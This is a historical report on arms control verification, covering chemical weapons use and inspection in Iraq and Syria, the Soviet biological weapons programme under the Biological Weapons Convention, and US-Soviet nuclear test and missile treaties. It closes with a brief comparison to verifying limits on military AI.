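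Iraq, also a party, went further in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988. It made about 210 tons of tabun and 800 tons of sarin. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* dates the first battlefield use of a nerve agent to February 1984 at Majnoon Island, where tabun poisoned several thousand people and killed more than 300 within half an hour. Estimates of the number poisoned over the whole war exceed 100,000. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed thousands of civilians.

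In 1984, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used gas. The Security Council waited until 1986 to name Iraq as the user and imposed no penalty. The United States feared an Iranian victory and gave Iraq military intelligence. In 1985, however, a group of mostly Western governments began coordinating export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, after learning that their companies had sold such ingredients to Iraq.

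Iraq denied using gas despite abundant evidence. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price takes the denials as a sign that even violators regarded gas as illegitimate. He may be right, but the norm did not stop Iraq from gassing the people of Halabja.

Japan used gas in China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, also against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. But Price and Tannenwald list wars in which armies refrained from using chemical weapons even though they did not fear retaliation, including France's war in Algeria and America's wars in Korea and Vietnam, although American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

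### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as a delayed response to Iraq's attacks. The Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons, and removes the right to retaliate in kind. It now has 193 members.

Each member has 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the parts of its chemical industry that handle relevant substances. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declared stocks and watch their destruction. They also routinely inspect civilian plants, because many ingredients of nerve agents have ordinary uses.

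Routine inspections cover only what a government has declared. For anything else, the Convention provides challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the search only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. To protect unrelated secrets, the host may cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. In the Convention's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection. A government that asked for one would risk exposing its intelligence sources, and a search that found nothing would help to clear the accused.

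By July 2023, members had destroyed every stock they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, Russian operatives used a nerve agent of the Novichok family in England, according to the British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies this.

### Syria gives up its declared stock

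Syria had not joined the Convention when rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death tolls ranging from 1,144 to 1,466. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin but had no authority to say who was responsible.

President Obama had warned Syria against using chemical weapons and now prepared air strikes. The threat was serious, but he might not have carried it out. The British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which it might well have refused. Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad agreed, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September. Assad gave up a weapon he could partly replace and avoided an attack that might have made him lose the civil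 war.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014, and other countries destroyed them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) also confirms the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

### What Syria kept, and how it used it

The inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. From 2014, they raised 26 issues with it, some involving possibly large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. They had resolved only seven by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others. The inspectors had a right to visit any site in the country, but in practice they needed the cooperation of a government that was hiding weapons from them during a war.

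Chlorine attacks in Syria began in 2014, before all the declared chemicals had left the country. The Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but lets states keep it for purifying water and for its many industrial uses, so no disarmament mission could have removed it.

Syria, however, was supposed to have no sarin. On 24 March 2017, a Syrian jet dropped a sarin bomb near the village of Ltamenah, affecting at least 16 people, according to the OPCW findings quoted in al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020). Eleven days later, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved. Chlorine attacks continued, and one in April 2018 killed dozens in Douma, near Damascus. American, British and French forces then struck several sites linked to the chemical programme.

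Reports of attacks became rare after that. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but his forces had also just retaken the suburbs around Damascus, so he had less use for gas.

### Russia's vetoes and the suspension

In 2013, the Security Council resolved to impose measures on Syria if it broke the agreement, but any measures needed a further vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks. That autumn, Russia blocked three attempts to renew the mandate of the joint UN and OPCW panel that identified those responsible, and the panel closed.

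No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018, its members voted to let the organisation's investigators name the perpetrators. The new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks at Ltamenah. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues, but Syria did neither.

In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. The OPCW had never done this to a member before. The vote showed that a majority could get around Russia's veto, but Assad could easily bear the penalty. He had disclosed nothing more by the time rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

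### The search since Assad fell

The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the inspectors in. They began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, took samples, interviewed former weapons scientists and collected boxes of documents. At one site they found buried barrels containing a chemical warfare agent. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could identify their contents, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

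In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In June, Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites, the empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

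The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* stresses that the bombs were unfilled. In November, Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told members that inspectors had identified early that month what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

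The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, before Syria had met the original conditions. Members had decided in November 2025 to let the Council consider "any progress made" instead, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).

 The decision passed by consensus with 67 sponsors, according to DW. Russia supported it, while still accusing the OPCW of politicising its investigations.

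Self-interest is enough to explain al-Sharaa's cooperation. His government wants Western recognition and money for reconstruction, and the secrets it is revealing incriminate its enemies. It has detained 18 suspects and is preparing a first trial.

Syria says Israeli air strikes have at times halted the work. In October 2026, Dallafior warned that the OPCW might have to cut its Syrian deployments because members were paying their dues late, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* singles out the United States.

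### What each kind of pressure achieved

The threat of force in 2013 removed far more of Syria's chemical weapons than any other measure. American and Russian officials had estimated the stock at about 1,000 tonnes, not far below the 1,300 Syria later declared. Assad may have given up roughly what he thought outsiders already knew about and kept the weapons he thought they could not find. If so, the threat's effect was limited by what foreign intelligence could detect.

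Nobody yet knows what share of his chemical weapons Assad hid. The munitions found so far are few compared with the declared stock, but inspectors have not visited most of the suspected sites, and evidence may have disappeared since 2013. Removing the declared stock probably still saved lives. Syria's known sarin attacks after 2014 killed far fewer people than the attack on Ghouta, as one would expect if the government had only a small hidden reserve, though differences in targets and weather could also explain part of the gap.

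Inspectors correctly reported for a decade that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, but they could not make Assad complete it. Completing it required a change of government. The suspension of Syria's voting rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention had no visible effect on Assad, but it gave his successors something to regain by opening the sites to inspectors.

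## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring germs and toxins as weapons. Unlike the later Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it on the first day and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

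The Convention lets members keep dangerous germs for medicine and defensive research. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the treaty a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Weak oversight is common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight.

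### The United States gives up its weapons first

By 1972, the United States was already destroying its biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, though no treaty obliged him to. He extended the renunciation to toxins three months later and had the whole stockpile destroyed over the next three years. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the American programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of work.

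His decision did not depend on moral principle either. One reason the government gave was that germs are unpredictable. Officials doubted that such weapons had much military use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. An unscrupulous leader could have made the same choice for the same reasons, and later presidents had little to gain by reversing it.

When a country gives up a weapon unilaterally, its rival may not believe it. American and foreign reporters watched the United States destroy its biological weapons. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had itself encouraged such suspicion. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg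 and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that a secret biological programme existed.

### Biopreparat's civilian cover

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s and had weaponised anthrax, plague and smallpox. But by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that military commanders considered ending it. One reason was that few Soviet microbiologists understood modern genetics, because the state had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on biology until 1964.

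*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits two men with reviving the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and saw that the army was the quickest way to get it. He supposedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological programme, wanted to save it from officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. In 1971, a top-secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that would develop biological weapons while appearing to make medicines. Soviet leaders had therefore already decided to expand the programme when they signed the treaty.

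Biopreparat's cover was convincing because the Soviet Union had a large, genuine industry that produced drugs and dietary supplements by the same methods. Biopreparat secretly reported to a directorate of the General Staff. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, Biopreparat had some forty research and production facilities, and about half of its staff worked on cures and antidotes. The same source puts the staff of the whole Soviet programme at 25,000 to 32,000, while other estimates reach 65,000. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

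Zilinskas lists 15 bacteria and viruses that the expanded programme turned into weapons. They included smallpox, plague, anthrax, four livestock diseases and the Marburg virus, which kills most of the people it infects. Scientists also altered the genes of some germs to make them deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

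American intelligence agencies heard rumours of the accident that October and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 in satellite images from the spring. In 1980, they concluded that an accidental release of anthrax had probably caused the outbreak, but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, was sceptical. After Soviet doctors presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, he called the meat explanation plausible, and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. The US government had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated.

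Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) started from an official list of 68 dead. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not show anthrax and added an unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors. From interviews and records, they worked out where 66 of these 77 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. They placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

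The date came from five reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at an army base inside it. The classes began on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month.

This showed where the anthrax came from but not whether the site had broken the treaty. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped. Outsiders knew of dozens of deaths and had a map of the plume, but they still needed insiders' testimony to establish what Compound 19 was for.

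### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

That testimony came mainly from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who left in 1989, had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, and Ken Alibek, who left in 1992, had been its deputy director (University of Maryland, 2013). Their accounts showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the programme. After the accident, the Soviet Union had moved anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. American experts first saw the plant in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

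Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, he told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and that the outbreak had come from a weapons facility. Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop. That September, Russia promised in a signed statement with the United States and Britain to let their experts visit its biological sites.

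Russia never opened its military institutes to outsiders. Yeltsin may have been sincere about closing the programme, but Zilinskas writes that the defence ministry undermined his attempt and kept the institutes' work secret. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has denied that the Soviet programme was ever offensive. Zilinskas believes that parts of it survive, though he acknowledges that outsiders cannot know what the institutes have done since the early 1990s.

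### Why Soviet leaders cheated

The Soviet documents on the decision remain classified, and the scientists who later spoke about the programme were not senior enough to have witnessed the decision. Explanations of the leaders' motives therefore rest partly on inference.

One motive was the belief that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed recalled compulsory KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. As evidence, the KGB claimed that Washington had moved the work into universities and companies. But Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended. Military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. Many officers may have believed the briefings, while the people who gave them found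 that belief convenient.

If disbelief was the main cause, inspections in the United States might have weakened the case for cheating. But there is evidence that some generals wanted the weapons anyway, and inspections would have mattered less to them. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in nuclear arms and was eager to copy any new American technology. Former scientists guessed that the army would have used smallpox or plague against Americans who survived a nuclear war, and some named China as a target. Secrecy fits such plans better than it fits deterrence, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

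The risk of getting caught was low, and so was the penalty. The programme was more secret than even the nuclear one. When the United States concluded that the Soviet Union was cheating, it responded mainly with public accusations. It had also given up its own biological weapons before the treaty took effect and showed no sign of wanting them back, so Soviet leaders had little reason to fear that cheating would lead it to rearm.

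### Why inspection is hard

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why biology is hard to inspect. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how differently armies and companies develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

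| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: states can watch from outside |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states can accept close inspection | Biotechnology since 1953: close inspection is both necessary and risky |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they studied, they place five there: biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and Vaynman and Volpe count the Convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify it properly. Their theory explains less well why the equally widespread chemical industry accepts routine inspections, since they describe both chemical and biological agents as weapons confined to specialised military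 units.

The Soviet programme shows how hard it can be to tell offensive research from defensive research, which often went on in the same institutes. The treaty allows some work with anthrax, so an inspector who found it in a Sverdlovsk freezer would not have proved a violation. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, claimed that the site had held only a few ampoules for testing vaccines. But the plant at Stepnogorsk could make 300 tons of anthrax spores, a capacity no vaccine programme needs. Inspectors with free access to it would probably have recognised a violation, though they could have missed a small laboratory elsewhere.

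### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

In the 1990s, members of the Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. These are the two difficulties in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, though the United States also had an unusually large biotechnology industry to protect. The talks required consensus, so any one state could block a decision, and they ended without a protocol.

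Members returned to the subject in 2022 by setting up a working group to strengthen the Convention. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the White House published no plan, and that American officials who discussed the idea in Geneva that December hardly mentioned verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out a more basic obstacle, which is that AI cannot create a verification regime the members have not agreed to.

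The working group also operates by consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 and continued into 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that month, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, as warning that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

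The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Even if the group fully succeeds, inspections would not start soon, because the draft discussed in December 2025 proposed a further working group to develop verification measures and consider whether to make them binding.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Civilian work can easily serve a military purpose in both biology and AI. Wan and colleagues note that a state can use civilian hardware to develop an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. It can also switch a model built for logistics to finding targets, much as a drug factory can switch to growing anthrax. Monitors who counted the chips in a computing centre would not know what its models were for.

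Armies want AI more than they wanted biological weapons. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his government saw little military use for them, and Soviet commanders had considered doing the same before Ovchinnikov and Smirnov intervened. The Pentagon already uses an AI system called Maven to help select targets. A leader who renounced military AI would take away something generals rely on, so Nixon's example gives little reason to expect leaders to do so without a treaty.

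## Missile and nuclear test treaties between Washington and Moscow

In May 1972, the Soviet Union signed two agreements with the United States that limited nuclear missiles and the defences against them, and it mostly kept to them. Six weeks earlier, it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was already preparing to break. The same leaders, facing the same enemy, cheated on a huge scale on biological weapons but only in minor ways on the missile agreements. American satellites could count missile silos but could not see inside a vaccine plant. The United States could also respond to Soviet missiles by building more of its own, whereas it had given up its germ weapons.

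Neither government trusted the other, yet some agreed limit on their nuclear forces or tests has applied ever since 1963.

| Agreement | Main limit | Main means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Satellites, aircraft and ground stations | Has no end date |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | No additional missile silos | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
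| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites | United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Inspectors, satellites and shared data | Expired in 2009 |
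| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspectors, satellites and shared data | Expired in February 2026 |

### Three inspections a year or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from a small earthquake, and the scientists left open who would staff the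 posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit.

The three governments stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. This informal pause had no inspectors, but CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that it held for nearly three years, under two American presidents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended it in September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. He broke an understanding rather than a treaty, and President Eisenhower had already announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

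The main dispute in the talks on a permanent test ban was how many times a year foreigners could visit the sites of unexplained tremors. Washington first wanted 20 visits. Moscow offered three in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time. In December 1962 Khrushchev again offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had hinted that Washington would accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

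Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. A rough calculation supports this. The original American figure of 20 was meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among them and inspectors had chosen sites at random, seven visits would have given them about a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about 27%. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, which would have raised both figures. Seven visits were clearly better than three, but a leader who feared exposure would have hesitated to test in secret under either number.

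Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five visits, if the two sides could agree on how they would work. Conservative senators and the American military wanted more certainty. They drew support from new data suggesting that tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, though the data later proved misleading.

Khrushchev worried instead about exposing Soviet weakness. He wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." British ministers had refused inspection for the same reason in 1932. Khrushchev's talk of spies also had some basis, because Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site, but these could not prevent inspectors from seeing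 the Soviet Union's weakness once they arrived.

The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, which quotes the American negotiator Averell Harriman's telegrams from Moscow, reports that Khrushchev told him on 15 July 1963 that he would allow no inspections. Seeing no point in arguing, Harriman and his British colleague settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Harriman came to think that Khrushchev's main purpose was to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, which was developing a bomb and would refuse to sign. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev had reason to sign the treaty even if he felt no horror of fallout.

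The Soviet Union and the United States had exploded more than 550 weapons in the atmosphere before the treaty and exploded none there afterwards. France and China never signed, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the ban did little to slow the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their approval conditional on continued testing, and the two superpowers moved their programmes underground.

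Both countries broke the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. National Security Archive (2013) documents repeated leaks on both sides, beginning with a Soviet test in January 1965. An American test in December 1970 sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected particles from it. Washington and Moscow complained to each other in private but said little in public, which an American official called a "gentlemen's agreement". Publicity might have turned opinion against the underground tests that both governments wanted to continue, so each had a reason to protect the other from embarrassment. The leaks harmed public health more than they affected either side's military position.

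### Counting silos from orbit

Khrushchev objected to foreigners on Soviet soil, but he seems to have minded satellite photography less. According to a document from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American agency that runs spy satellites, he reportedly told a journalist in July 1963 that satellites could do the work of disarmament inspectors.

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in August 1960. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how CORONA satellites covered huge areas to find targets, and GAMBIT satellites then took detailed pictures of a few of them. From these pictures, analysts could estimate the range of a missile or the load of a bomber. By 1968, American analysts were confident enough to state flatly that the Soviet Union had begun no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA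 would have photographed any that existed.

That confidence made the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, possible. Missile silos take many months to dig and cannot be moved, so the two sides agreed to stop building them, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 and the United States with 1,054. They did not try to count missiles in storage, because cameras could not see them.

The agreement used the euphemism "national technical means" for satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The second promise did not require either country to change its existing building practices, so a roofed shipyard could keep its roof. The treaty thus protected spying by satellite. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found ten such promises of non-interference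 among 33 treaties with verification measures, all in bilateral agreements.

SALT I's weakness was that it limited launchers but not warheads. The United States was developing missiles that could each release several warheads at separate targets, and it assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. One proposal was to ban tests that released multiple objects in space. But American spy satellites also released several film capsules, and Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office reported that outside observers could not reliably distinguish these releases from missile tests. A colleague added that Congress would never fund secret tests that broke a ban, while Soviet leaders faced no such check.

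Verification was one obstacle to limiting warheads. Another was that the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and wanted to use it. Both sides therefore kept to the limit on silos but continued to add warheads to the missiles inside them.

Officials also overestimated what the satellites could verify. During the negotiations, people at the National Reconnaissance Office tried to caution colleagues who thought the satellites' cameras could check almost anything. To save money, the Nixon administration had cancelled HEXAGON, the satellite meant to replace CORONA, in 1969. It reversed the decision after the CIA pointed out that the American proposals at SALT all assumed HEXAGON would fly.

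### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles. President Lyndon Johnson had set out the reasoning in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. If either country built defences, he argued, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them, and both would bear "colossal costs" without becoming safer. His argument relied on Kosygin's concern for Soviet money and security, not on any concern for American lives.

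A nationwide defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build. The treaty therefore let each side build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, where they could warn of an attack but were poorly positioned to guide interceptors over the interior.

In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. American officials did not believe this and said publicly that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

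The United States stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter. In September 1987, Soviet officials let American congressmen walk around the unfinished building. In 1988, the United States announced that it would sign no new agreement on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In October 1989, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. Soviet officials explained that a lawful site in the far north would have cost much more.

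This is about as well as enforcement between rivals can go. The United States could see the breach years before the building could have been useful, and it had something the Soviet Union wanted. Resolving the breach still took six years and a new Soviet leadership. Nobody can say whether Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country when the project began, would have pulled the building down.

### Inspectors at a missile factory

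From the late 1970s, the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in western Europe. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the idea, was partly looking for a way to win congressional support for new weapons. Hawkish administrations often had to appear interested in arms control to get money from Congress. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev surprised Washington by accepting Reagan's proposal.

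A country can hide a mobile missile in a forest or a shed, so satellites alone could not establish that none remained. Early in 1987, American negotiators demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, meaning the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. Moscow had always refused anything similar, and some American officials expected it to refuse again. But Soviet leaders had come to value secrecy less, a change that *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) dates to the mid-1980s. Moscow accepted the principle and pointed out that it would have to apply to American sites too.

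American military commanders, intelligence agencies and defence companies now had to imagine Soviet inspectors demanding entry to a codebreaking centre or a stealth aircraft factory. That August, the United States withdrew its own proposal. It had a respectable reason: Gorbachev had just agreed to drop an earlier plan that let each side keep enough of these missiles to carry 100 warheads. Under a total ban, a single sighting of a missile would prove a breach, so monitors no longer had to keep an exact count. Still, the episode shows that Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applied to the open society as well as the closed one. The United States had demanded transparency without working out how inspections could harm its own security.

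The INF Treaty instead allowed short-notice inspections of sites that each side had declared, along with permanent monitors at one factory in each country. The Americans chose the plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, because it had assembled the SS-20 and was now assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that travelled in a similar canister and had a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's. An SS-20 might therefore have left the plant inside an SS-25 canister without anyone outside noticing.

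Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They watched the gates around the clock and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. From 1990, a powerful X-ray machine called CargoScan imaged part of each missile canister as it left, and the inspectors compared the dimensions of the stage inside with those of the SS-20. They could also have a few canisters opened each year. CargoScan was designed to show whether the stage matched the SS-20's while revealing little else about the missile in the canister, which was still part of the Soviet deterrent.

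Soviet officials were nervous even about that. In March 1990, during an argument over how the machine should operate, they sent several missiles out of the gate unscanned. The scans went ahead after the two governments settled the dispute. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a rocket plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

By the June 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet missiles included 239 SS-23s, also known as the Oka. Soviet generals insisted that the SS-23 could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty, and they resented Gorbachev for giving it up. This is one of the few clear cases in which an agreement made a military give up a new weapon that it already had and wanted to keep. The elimination was slightly incomplete, because the Soviet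 Union had supplied some SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling the American negotiators.

START I, signed in 1991, extended this style of inspection to long-range missiles and bombers. It also addressed a grievance from the years of SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified but both sides promised to respect. The Soviet Union had encrypted the radio signals from its missile tests to keep the United States from measuring the missiles' performance. START I required each side to broadcast most of these signals without encryption and hand over recordings.

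### The 9M729

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, on the assumption that the banned missiles were gone for good. A few years later, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States named it, Russia said it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

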